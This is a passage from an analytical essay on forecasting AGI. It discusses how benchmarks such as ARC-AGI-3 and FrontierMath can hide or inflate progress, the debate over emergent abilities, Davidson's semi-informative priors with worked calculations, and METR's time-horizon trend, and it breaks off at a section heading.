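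If both claims hold, a narrow program will beat a partial general system on any test. In that case, a project with a low score may still be on the right path, and a high score may only mean that someone wrote a good narrow program. Goertzel and Wigmore say they have proved nothing, but they conclude that developers shouldn't worry much about getting impressive results along the way, since two thirds of an AGI may be no more useful than two thirds of a human brain.

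In the comments, one reader proposed a compound test made of many different tasks. Goertzel replied that a collection of specialised programs, one for each task, would still beat a general system until that system was quite advanced. He thought it more promising to use a wide range of tasks that none of the competitors knew in advance, because nobody could write specialised programs for them. He predicted that most AGI programs would do very poorly on such a test up to some critical level, then make a large jump, and then improve steadily.

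A commenter who worked with brain-injured patients offered some support for the ten-component picture. Damage to any of several brain areas can impair working memory, which suggests that those areas have to work together. But people who lose one ability to an injury often keep most of the others, which is not what that picture predicts.

### Whether the argument excuses failure

A team with no results after ten years can say that eight of its ten components are in place, whether or not it has built any of them. Goertzel and Wigmore had their own project to defend, which is a reason for caution, but they also wrote that they would love to have a rigorous test to show to sceptics and funders.

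If narrow programs can pass every test, then tests show progress about as often when AGI is far off as when it is near. Passing a test is therefore no evidence that AGI is near. A team that uses this argument to dismiss poor demonstrations can't cite impressive ones either, and the demonstrations give neither the team nor its critics a reason to change their initial probability estimates.

However, this reply depends on the claim about narrow programs. The table's bottom row applies to someone who accepts synergy but thinks that narrow programs would fail a particular test. She can discount years of low scores and still treat a high score as strong evidence.

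Goertzel agreed in the comments that people can measure progress within a particular approach, as long as they trust the approach. Critics could therefore ask a team to list its components, say how it will test each one, and specify the point at which the components should start to improve each other's performance. If the components pass their tests but this improvement doesn't appear, that counts against the theory.

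### What general-purpose models have changed

Since 2011, AI systems that few people would call complete have proved useful for many things. Hendrycks and his co-authors built a test battery and found that AI systems were very weak at storing new long-term memories, which looks like a missing component. The ten-component picture implies that such systems should be severely handicapped across the board, yet they write software and solve research-level mathematics.

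General systems have also overtaken narrow ones on tests that seemed to suit narrow ones, so the claim that a narrow program wins on any test looks false. One such test is ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles released in March 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in that year's contest solved 24 percent, using methods tuned to such puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, solved 31 percent, and 54 percent with extra software that refined its answers. The comparison is rough, because the contest used a separate set of hidden puzzles and the winning entry cost $0.20 per puzzle against $0.81 for Gemini. But by July 2026 another general model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, had solved 90.4 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

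Narrow programs led for a while on ARC-AGI-3. A small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen won a preview contest in the summer of 2025 with a score of 12.58 percent. None of the general-purpose models tested on the finished version the following March reached 1 percent. The games were different, so the gap between those scores isn't meaningful, but Goertzel and Wigmore would have expected the narrow program to score higher.

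The success of today's models suggests that partial systems can be far more capable than Goertzel and Wigmore expected, though some abilities may still need several parts at once. A defender of their theory could reply that these models are bundles of narrow skills, so their success proves nothing about partial general systems. *ARC-AGI-3* partly supports this reply, arguing that the models reason well only where they have enough knowledge of the field and training gave them exact feedback. But if every success can count as narrow, no result could refute the theory. A forecaster who accepts that partial systems can be this capable might give the theory that the parts work only together a weight of 20 percent instead of 50. In the earlier example, seeing no progress would then lower her probability from 20 percent to about 8 percent instead of 13.

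### How a coarse score hides progress

Steady progress can look like no progress if the scoring is coarse. Suppose a task takes ten steps, a single mistake ruins it, and the system is equally reliable at every step. The system's chance of success is then its accuracy on one step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing ten steps | Expected successes on 48 such tasks |
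|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 17 |

An increase in accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 is as large as one from 0.7 to 0.9. On a test of 48 tasks, the first increase would produce one or two successes, which an observer might attribute to luck, while the second would look like a breakthrough.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, is scored this way. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model gets one point for a correct final answer and none otherwise, so a solution that goes wrong only on its last line gets no points.

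ARC-AGI-3 gives partial credit, but very little. For each level of a game, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a human needed by the number the AI used, and squares the result. An AI that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 gets 1 percent for that level. In a game with five levels, the first level counts for a fifteenth of the score. A system must also stop after using five times the human number of actions. A system that finished the first level of every game just inside that limit would score (1/5)² × 1/15, or 0.27 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 0.2 percent at launch. Someone who saw only that total couldn't tell whether it had learned the basics of every game, done well on a few levels, or passed some first levels by chance, as random play occasionally does.

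Repeated attempts make a test more sensitive. If a model solves a certain problem one time in ten, a single run will probably fail, but at least one of 32 runs will succeed about 97 percent of the time. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had already solved. That is better evidence of a real limit than one failed run would be.

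### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities. On some tasks small language models did no better than chance, but models above a certain size suddenly did much better. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) gives multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian as examples. Deep Ganguli and colleagues concluded in 2022 that dangerous abilities might also appear without warning as models grew.

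Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. An exact-match score gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When they looked instead at the probability that models gave to the right answer, most of the curves rose smoothly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the mechanism as a formula:

A_s = P(Z_s > τ)

Suppose the pass mark on a test is 70, and each model's scores vary around its average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. If successively larger models average 50, 60, 70 and 80, the share of attempts that pass will be almost zero, 2 percent, 50 percent and 98 percent. The average score rises by ten points each time, but anyone who saw only the pass rates would report a sudden jump in ability.

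*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a way to check whether a jump in a pass/fail score is real or results from the pass mark. Researchers would score the same models with both the pass/fail measure and a continuous one, then use the continuous curve from before the jump to predict the model size at which the jump should come. If the prediction is right, the pass mark explains the jump. A break in the continuous score itself would be evidence of a real jump.

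Schaeffer and colleagues allowed that some jumps could be real, and later work has found candidates. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary use, changed abruptly and together in small models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which reviews this and similar work, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all of them, and leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. Much of the newer evidence tracks a single model through training, whereas Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes, so the newer evidence doesn't simply reinstate their claim.

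Schaeffer and colleagues' result is encouraging for forecasters because it suggests that a finer measure can often reveal progress that a coarse one hides. But their measure requires a known right answer. For example, we can check how much probability a model gives to "408" as the product of 17 and 24. General intelligence has no equivalent right answer, so nobody can compute how close a model came to it.

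### How long near-zero scores lasted

Three recent tests give some idea of how quickly a very low score can change. The table shows leading scores over time, with the system that achieved each one.

| Test | Came out | Earlier scores | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (contest winner, 2025), 31% (Gemini 3 Pro, late 2025) | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6), 1.5% (Claude Opus 4.8), 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol), 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
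| ARC-AGI-3, with the company's own memory features | March 2026 | 38.3% (GPT-5.6 Sol, public games only) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 6.3% (o4-mini), 13% (GPT-5 Pro), 19% (Gemini 3 Pro), 31% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 38% (GPT-5.4 Pro, 2026) |

On ARC-AGI-2, any near-zero period had ended within eight months, by the time the 2025 contest closed. On ARC-AGI-3 in its standard setup, the best score stayed below 2 percent until the summer. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent, and its successor scored 7.8 percent about three months later, as Alberto noted in July in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. He added that if the trend continued, the test would be solved by the end of the year. That forecast proved roughly right, and slightly cautious if the score with OpenAI's memory features is counted.

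Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reported that most leading models scored zero in July 2025 on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, whose problems can take experts weeks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later put GPT-5 Pro at 13 percent, or six problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record from 19 to 31 percent in early 2026. Before that run, models had collectively solved 13 of the 48 private problems, or 27 percent, so the 19 percent record understated what they could do. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38 percent.

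Flaws in the test caused some of the early failures. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed another 7. If a problem's official answer is wrong, a model that solves it correctly gets no credit. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the institute also raised the limit on how much text a model could process per problem tenfold in November 2025, because models kept reaching it. The early and late scores are therefore not fully comparable.

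The ARC-AGI-3 results partly fit Goertzel's 2011 prediction. The benchmark's games are about as close as anyone has come to tasks that competitors don't know in advance, and general models did very badly on them before improving enormously. But the models' scores passed through 1.5, 7.8 and 30.2 percent on the way, which is closer to a steep climb than to a single jump, and nobody has shown that the improvement came from components starting to work together.

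Training on similar puzzles may explain some of the rise. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, and The Decoder reports that the model improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. In one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, it did worse than the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. These results are a reason not to read the whole rise as a gain in general ability, though they don't show that Anthropic trained for the test.

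These three tests are also not a fair sample, because people talk about tests on which systems have recently improved. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the unsolved problems in another Epoch AI collection. The three cases show that a score can rise from near zero within months, but not how often this happens.

### When the setup hides the ability

ARC-AGI-3 also provides a real example of the detection rule. After GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent, OpenAI's researchers looked at how the model was playing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and short notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the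 oldest moves.

OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the model's reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the same games. The statement that "humans can solve 100 percent" means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The low score partly measured how well the model could play without its earlier reasoning and older material, so a forecaster could not conclude from that score alone that the model couldn't learn a new game.

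OpenAI had an interest in finding a fault in the test, but Chollet accepted the main point, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out software built to beat the test but allowed general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report them and the cost.

His distinction matters because a test can understate a model's ability when the model works alone, and can just as easily overstate it when the model uses software built for the task. On one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 percent alone and 97.1 percent with software from a team at Duke University. On another, it scored 0.0 percent with or without the software. The result on the first game shows that the model could see the screen and play well once it had a suitable strategy. The result on the second suggests that the strategy came largely from the people who wrote the software.

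ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's standard score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed, and that it scored at least 96.7 percent with the adapter. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those scores come from different setups.

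### How authors choose the tasks

A new test usually starts with low scores by design, because a test that machines could already pass would be of little use. ARC Prize looks for puzzles that are easy for people and hard for machines, and FrontierMath uses problems meant to challenge experts. A near-zero score at launch is therefore likely whether AGI is near or far, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A score that stays near zero after developers have had a year or two to work on the test is more informative.

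The newest example is a set of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Epoch AI published on 1 September 2026. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom say that Bloom picked them from 652 problems that were still open in August, which excluded any that AI had already solved. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3 percent, with a budget of $300 per problem. Mathematicians hadn't solved these problems either, so a machine that matched a good mathematician might well have scored zero. The low score therefore isn't a sign that AI has made little progress.

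Benchmark authors also need tasks they can score. FrontierMath requires an answer that a computer program can check, the Erdős problems require a formal proof that software can verify, and ARC-AGI-3 uses games with fixed rules and a definite end. Developers can use the same kind of automatic checking to train their models. If *ARC-AGI-3* is right that models improve fastest where they get exact feedback, progress should come first on the tasks that are easiest to score. A quick rise from zero on such a test may therefore be weak evidence of progress on work that is hard to score, such as running a school or deciding which research question is worth ten years of effort. We may see no measured progress on that work simply because hardly anyone has tried to measure it.

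## What decades of trying without success show

Even a forecaster who trusts no test of partial progress knows that people have tried to build AGI for decades and, by most accounts, haven't succeeded. Critics often treat this record as strong evidence that AGI won't arrive soon. Davidson (2021) worked out how strong it is in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the Dartmouth conference founded the field of AI, and who has since received a yearly update with the number of AI researchers, the computing power they used, and the news that AGI doesn't exist yet. He then asks what probability this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

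### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable a sunrise tomorrow is if all we know is that the sun has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise and that, before the first day, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After n sunrises, the chance of another is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

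For AI, a year without AGI takes the place of a sunrise. After 64 such years, from 1956 to 2020, the chance of another is 65/66. The chance of 16 more in a row is:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80 percent

That leaves a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

Applied in 1956, before any failures, the same rule gives AI researchers a 50 percent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. Those chances are too high, because ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast, and people knew this in 1956. The result also depends on how long we make each trial. If each trial lasts two years, the chance of success in the first ten years is 83 percent, and if each lasts a month, it is 99 percent.

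The 20 percent figure is based on this mistake. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is the run of failures so far, but there was good reason for doubt before anyone had tried. Davidson gives the example of someone who guesses that a month-old building will stand for only one more month, ignoring the fact that most buildings last much longer.

### Davidson's four inputs

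Davidson keeps the idea of repeated trials but lets the forecaster choose four things that the calculation above took for granted:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first unit of effort, before any failure. He writes it as 1/N. Laplace's rule sets N at 2.
- The number of virtual successes, v, reflects how firmly the forecaster holds that first estimate. The higher v is, the less each failure changes it. Laplace's rule sets v at 1.
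- The start date is when failures begin to count.
- The definition of a trial can be a year, or a given amount of research or computing power.

After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is:

1 / (N + n/v)

The table shows what v does for a forecaster who starts with a yearly chance of 1/100.

| Virtual successes (v) | Yearly chance after 50 failures | Yearly chance after 100 failures |
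|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1,100 |
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 |

If the yearly chance were 1/100, 100 failures in a row would still happen about 37 percent of the time. Cutting the estimate to 1/1,100 is therefore an overreaction, while 1/110 makes sense only for someone who was already very sure how hard the task was. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1 for v, which controls how far failures lower the estimate.

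With v = 1, the formula for several trials is simple. The chance of failing on the next trial is (N + n − 1)/(N + n). If that trial fails, n goes up by one, so the chance of failing again is (N + n)/(N + n + 1). Over m trials, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, and the chance of failing every time is:

(N + n − 1) / (N + n + m − 1)

Subtracting this from 1 gives:

chance of success within m further trials = m / (N + n + m − 1)

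Davidson's central value for N is 300. With 64 failures and 16 years to go, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2 percent. With N = 2, the same formula gives 16/81, which is Laplace's 20 percent.

### How little 64 failures change

With Davidson's central numbers, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance of success only slightly, from 1/300 to 1/364. A forecaster who ignored the failures would give AGI a 5.1 percent chance over 16 years instead of 4.2 percent.

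The update is small for someone who started with N = 300, because they would have given 64 straight failures a probability of 299/363, or 82 percent. An optimist who started with N = 10 would have given those failures a probability of only 12 percent, and should now cut the yearly chance of success from 1/10 to 1/74.

The likelihood ratio shows the same thing. Suppose a forecaster gives N = 100 and N = 1,000 a weight of 50 percent each. The probability of 64 failures is 61 percent if N = 100 and 94 percent if N = 1,000, a ratio of about 0.65, so the weight on N = 100 falls to 39 percent. If she had instead split her weight equally between N = 10 and N = 100, the weight on N = 10 would fall to 17 percent. Decades of failure are therefore strong evidence against forecasts of quick success, but weak evidence for choosing between a forecast that AGI will take a century and one that it will take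 a millennium.

Decades of failure also do little to show that AGI is impossible, unless the forecaster expected early success. If a forecaster with N = 300 starts with a 20 percent probability that nobody can ever build it, 64 failures raise that to 23 percent. For a forecaster with N = 10, the same failures raise it to 67 percent, because so many failures would be unlikely if such a promising project could succeed.

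Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 well below 5 percent must be relying mainly on a low first-trial probability. In effect, they think that a well-informed person in 1956 should have expected AGI to take hundreds or thousands of years. They may be right, but they need an argument for that other than the decades of failure since.

The same formula can be applied as of the end of 2026, though this calculation is not Davidson's. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, there will have been 70 failures, and the chance of it arriving in the ten years to the end of 2036 will be 10/(300 + 70 + 10 − 1), which is 10/379, or 2.6 percent. This is lower than the earlier 4.2 percent almost entirely because less time remains. The chance over the next 16 years, to the end of 2042, would be 16/385, which still rounds to 4.2 percent.

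### Where N comes from

Since the failures move the estimate so little, most of the answer depends on N. Davidson looked for it in four reference classes.

The reference class he considers most relevant is ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out the fields that failed, he adjusts for this and settles on a cautious estimate of a 1/300 chance of success in the first year, which implies a 25 percent chance within the first hundred years. A more optimistic reading gives a first-year chance of 1/50.

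He also considers technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020. If ten of them would transform society, and we expect fewer than half of one to arrive in ten years, the first-trial probability for each should be below about 1/100. This checks the whole method, which would be doubtful if it predicted a revolution every few years. A commenter on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* noted that the same prior should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and treatments that extend life faster than people age. After 64 failures each, ten such technologies would produce an average of 0.4 successes in 16 years with N = 300, which isn't absurd, and 1.2 with N = 50.

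Another class is technology that transformed work and society. Davidson assumes that this has happened twice and, allowing for faster progress in modern times, derives an upper limit of 1 in 130. The last class is notable mathematical conjectures, where AI Impacts found that an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year. This class has the best data of the four, but Davidson thinks it is the least informative about AGI, because proving a theorem isn't much like building a machine.

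On this basis, he favours a first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100. He calls each argument fairly weak and says he picked these classes because he could get numbers from them, not because they were the most relevant. The table shows how much the choice affects the results. The last column gives the new calculation for the end of 2026.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, seen from 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
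|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The start date matters less. With N = 300, starting in 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable, raises the 2020 figure from 4.2 to 4.8 percent. Counting every year since 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since then, lowers it to 0.2 percent, but this gives ancient years the same weight as modern ones even though no one was seriously trying to build AGI. When Davidson instead weights each year by the technological or economic progress made in it, all the centuries before 1956 add up to roughly 140 to 220 modern years, and the figure is about 3 percent.

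### Counting effort instead of years

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, since a year in which ten people work on a problem counts as much as one in which 10,000 do. Davidson therefore tries defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years so far. Under this definition, a field whose total grows at a steady percentage rate gets the same number of trials every year, and a faster-growing field gets more. He assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

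To set the first-trial probability, he supposes that the yearly estimate would have been right for a field growing at 4.3 percent a year, the average for American research since 1930. AI research has grown at about 11 percent a year, judging by the number of published papers, so each year of it contains about two and a half times as many trials as a typical year. As a rough check, the 64 past years become 160 trials and the 16 future years become 40, and the formula gives 40/(300 + 160 + 40 − 1), or 8 percent. Faster growth adds both past failures and future attempts, but with N as large as 300, the added attempts have the larger effect on the result.

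Defining trials by computing power raises the estimate further. Each trial is then a 1 percent increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Davidson had to guess how much developers would spend on their largest training run by 2036, and he considered amounts from $100 million to $100 billion. (GPT-3, the largest in 2020, had cost about $4.6 million.) His central estimate of the chance of general intelligence by 2036 was 15 percent. Part of the increase comes from giving half the weight to versions that start counting late and so include few failures.

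He then combined the three kinds of trial, gave some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and adjusted the weights by how well each version had predicted the failures up to 2020.

| | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (per year) | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start date | 1956 | Mostly 1956 | Mostly 2000 |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
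| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on "AGI is impossible" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

These results are from 2021 and shouldn't be quoted as current odds. Davidson calculated that his central figure for 2036 would fall from 8 to 4.6 percent if AGI had not arrived by 2025, and most people would say it had not. Updating the figure properly would also require replacing his forecasts of research and spending.

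### A prior that is mostly judgement

Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), written on a draft, was one of three academic reviews that accompanied the report. He begins by complaining about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions, so that readers have to search for them. The most important assumption in this report is N. Changing it from 50 to 3,000 changes the 2036 figure by a factor of more than 20, and 64 years of evidence barely narrow that range.

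One reviewer called Davidson's report the most serious attempt at the question he had seen, but wouldn't have bet money on its conclusions. He objected to reducing the uncertainty to one probability. We would give heads a 50 percent chance whether we knew a coin was fair or knew nothing about it, so the number alone doesn't show how much we know. He would have kept a set of weighted probabilities, which could also lead to a different decision about how to prepare for AGI. Davidson replied that a single figure was the simplest place to start, and accepted that his report probably left out considerations nobody had thought of.

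A more basic weakness is that the method has no track record. Davidson suggests, as future work, listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter most in the twentieth century and checking how well the method would have predicted them. His range of 1 to 18 percent shows how much the answer changes when he varies his assumptions, but without such a test we don't know how often forecasts made this way come true.

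I still prefer the formula to the bare intuition it replaces, because two people who disagree about AGI can each state an N and discover that they disagree about what was reasonable to expect in 1956.

### What the yearly updates leave out

The person in isolation never learns what AI systems can do. Davidson excludes this evidence because he wants a starting point that other evidence can then adjust, but he admits that many people will consider it the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought leaving it out made his near-term estimates too high, since AI systems were far from AGI. After the rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 and similar tests, the omission could now make them too low.

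How much today's systems should raise a forecast of AGI by 2036 depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier those systems are to exist if AGI is coming by then than if it isn't. A forecaster who starts from 2.6 percent, or odds of about 1 to 37, and puts the ratio at 10 should end up at about 21 percent. She would need a ratio of about 37 to reach 50 percent. She shouldn't count the absence of AGI so far as further evidence against it, because the 2.6 percent already accounts for the 70 failures.

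Davidson says the method is of little use when people can measure what fraction of the way they have come, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. Fusion researchers can similarly measure energy gain, so a forecaster would learn more from their measurements than from the number of years since the first tokamak. The method is most useful for goals with no such measure, provided that people were really trying to reach them. For turning lead into gold, Davidson would use a much earlier start date, a higher probability that the goal is impossible, and a very small number of current researchers.

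### Whether the chance stays constant

The formula treats every trial as having the same underlying chance of success. The estimate falls after each failure only because the failure is evidence that the task is hard. This makes 1956 the single year in which AGI was most likely to arrive, which can't be right if later work builds on earlier work. Davidson discusses the problem in his report and in his reply to a review by Alan Hajek and Jeremy Strasser.

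His main answer is to split AGI into several independent parts, each with its own N, all of which are required. The chance of success then starts near zero, rises for some decades and slowly falls. If he keeps the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at 25 percent, the figure for 2036 rises from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two parts and 6.9 percent with 100, because probability previously assigned to the 1950s and 1960s must move to later years.

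This works only because the forecaster doesn't know how many parts are finished. Suppose she learns that three independent parts are missing after 64 years of work on each. Even under Laplace's very generous rule, each part has only a 20 percent chance of being finished by 2036, and the chance of finishing all three is 0.8 percent. With five missing parts, it is 0.03 percent. If Goertzel and Wigmore were right that general intelligence needs many parts working together, we would learn far more from the number of missing parts than from the number of years people have tried. However, independence is a strong assumption, since one discovery could supply several parts.

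A commenter on Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated explanation of the method, accepted the series of trials as a rough model but called the first-trial probability "useless", because no clear-cut first trial ever took place. That is true, but the method doesn't really need one. A forecaster can instead estimate how likely AGI was to arrive within the first hundred years of serious work. An estimate of 25 percent implies a first-trial probability of about 1 in 300, whether or not anything in 1956 counts as the first trial.

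The reviewer who disliked single probabilities raised a harder problem, which is that a breakthrough, a government hostile to AI research or a war over the technology could change the chance of success from one year to the next. A count of past failures would not reflect such a change. Davidson expects other reasonable models to change his result by less than a factor of two, though he describes his argument for this as inconclusive. The argument also assumes that nobody has a special reason to pick out the years before 2036, and many people now think they have such a reason.

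### What counts as a failure

Counting a year as a failure requires judging that AGI didn't arrive that year. This is easy for 1960, but for 2026 it depends on the definition. Researchers in the Cybernews poll who thought that AGI already existed would have stopped counting failures. Davidson's definition also requires AGI to cost no more than the humans it matches, so a year that produced a machine that matched people at everything but cost twice as much would still count as a failure.

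If people raise their standards for AGI whenever a machine meets them, they will keep counting failures however good machines become, and another year "without AGI" will be no evidence of how near the original goal is.

The definition of AGI should also affect N, since the first-trial probability should be higher for an easier goal. Davidson concedes that his method would probably not reflect a small change in the goal, because "an ambitious technology that a serious field is trying to build" describes the slightly easier version equally well. A forecaster who uses his numbers for a different definition therefore has to reconsider when to stop counting failures and how hard the goal looked at the start.

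## Forecasting from substitute measures

Davidson's method deliberately ignores what AI systems can already do. A forecaster who wants to use that evidence usually picks a substitute measure, something she can count in place of general intelligence. She fits a trend to the measure's past values, sets a threshold, and extrapolates to the date when the trend will cross it. Then she claims that crossing the threshold amounts to reaching AGI, or nearly so.

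The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, which METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, introduced in March 2025. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do software tasks that the system completes half the time. After METR updated its figures in January 2026, the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* said the recent growth rate suggested a median of three years to AGI, though it expected growth to slow.

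### How METR builds the time horizon

Most AI tests cannot measure long-term trends, because systems soon get nearly everything right and researchers then switch to a harder test with a different scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR addressed this by using the time humans take to complete a task as a common unit. METR combined three sets of tasks. The easiest are single steps that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest are research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours.

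METR paid experienced programmers to do the tasks and recorded how long they took. AI systems then attempted the same tasks. For each system METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success at each task length, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. In terms of odds, the curve is:

odds of success = (h / t)^b

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the system's horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is four hours and b is 1. The system then has a 50 percent chance on a four-hour task, 33 percent on an eight-hour task and 80 percent on a one-hour task, so its "80 percent horizon" is one hour. All of these times refer to how long a person would need. The system itself may work for only a few minutes.

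*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of the results. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 4 minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, these points form a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which is easy to extend to later dates.

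### From a trend to a date

Suppose the threshold is a task that would take a skilled person a month, or 160 working hours. Starting from Opus 4.6, the waiting time is:

doubling time × log₂(160 / 12)

The logarithm is about 3.7, so the horizon has to double about 3.7 times. The date then depends on the doubling time, for which METR has produced several estimates, starting with an original figure of seven months. The forum post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* gives 165 days for models since 2023 under the first version of METR's tasks and 131 days under the second. For models since 2024, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 109 days under the first version and 89 under the second.

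| Doubling time | Models and task version | Date for a one-month task |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Since 2019, first version | April 2028 |
| 165 days | Since 2023, first version | October 2027 |
| 131 days | Since 2023, second version | June 2027 |
| 109 days | Since 2024, first version | March 2027 |
| 89 days | Since 2024, second version | January 2027 |

All five rows use the same starting model and the same threshold, and the date still moves by 15 months.

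The starting value is uncertain too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. With a doubling time of 131 days, AI would reach the one-month task in November 2027 if the lower end is right and in the summer of 2026 if the upper end is right.

Someone planning to hand a month of work to a model would probably want it to succeed more than half the time. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80 percent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, at 4 hours in early 2026. Reaching one month would take 5.3 more doublings, and at 131 days per doubling, that would happen in early 2028.

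These dates are still much closer together than the answers to AI Impacts' 2023 survey, where two wordings of the question gave dates 69 years apart. They are also easy to check. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below 40 hours. She had started from the long-run trend and added a little in case recent progress was faster. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March she considered her forecast much too conservative. She had known of both a slower and a faster trend, but she couldn't yet tell from the data which to trust.

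### When the tasks change

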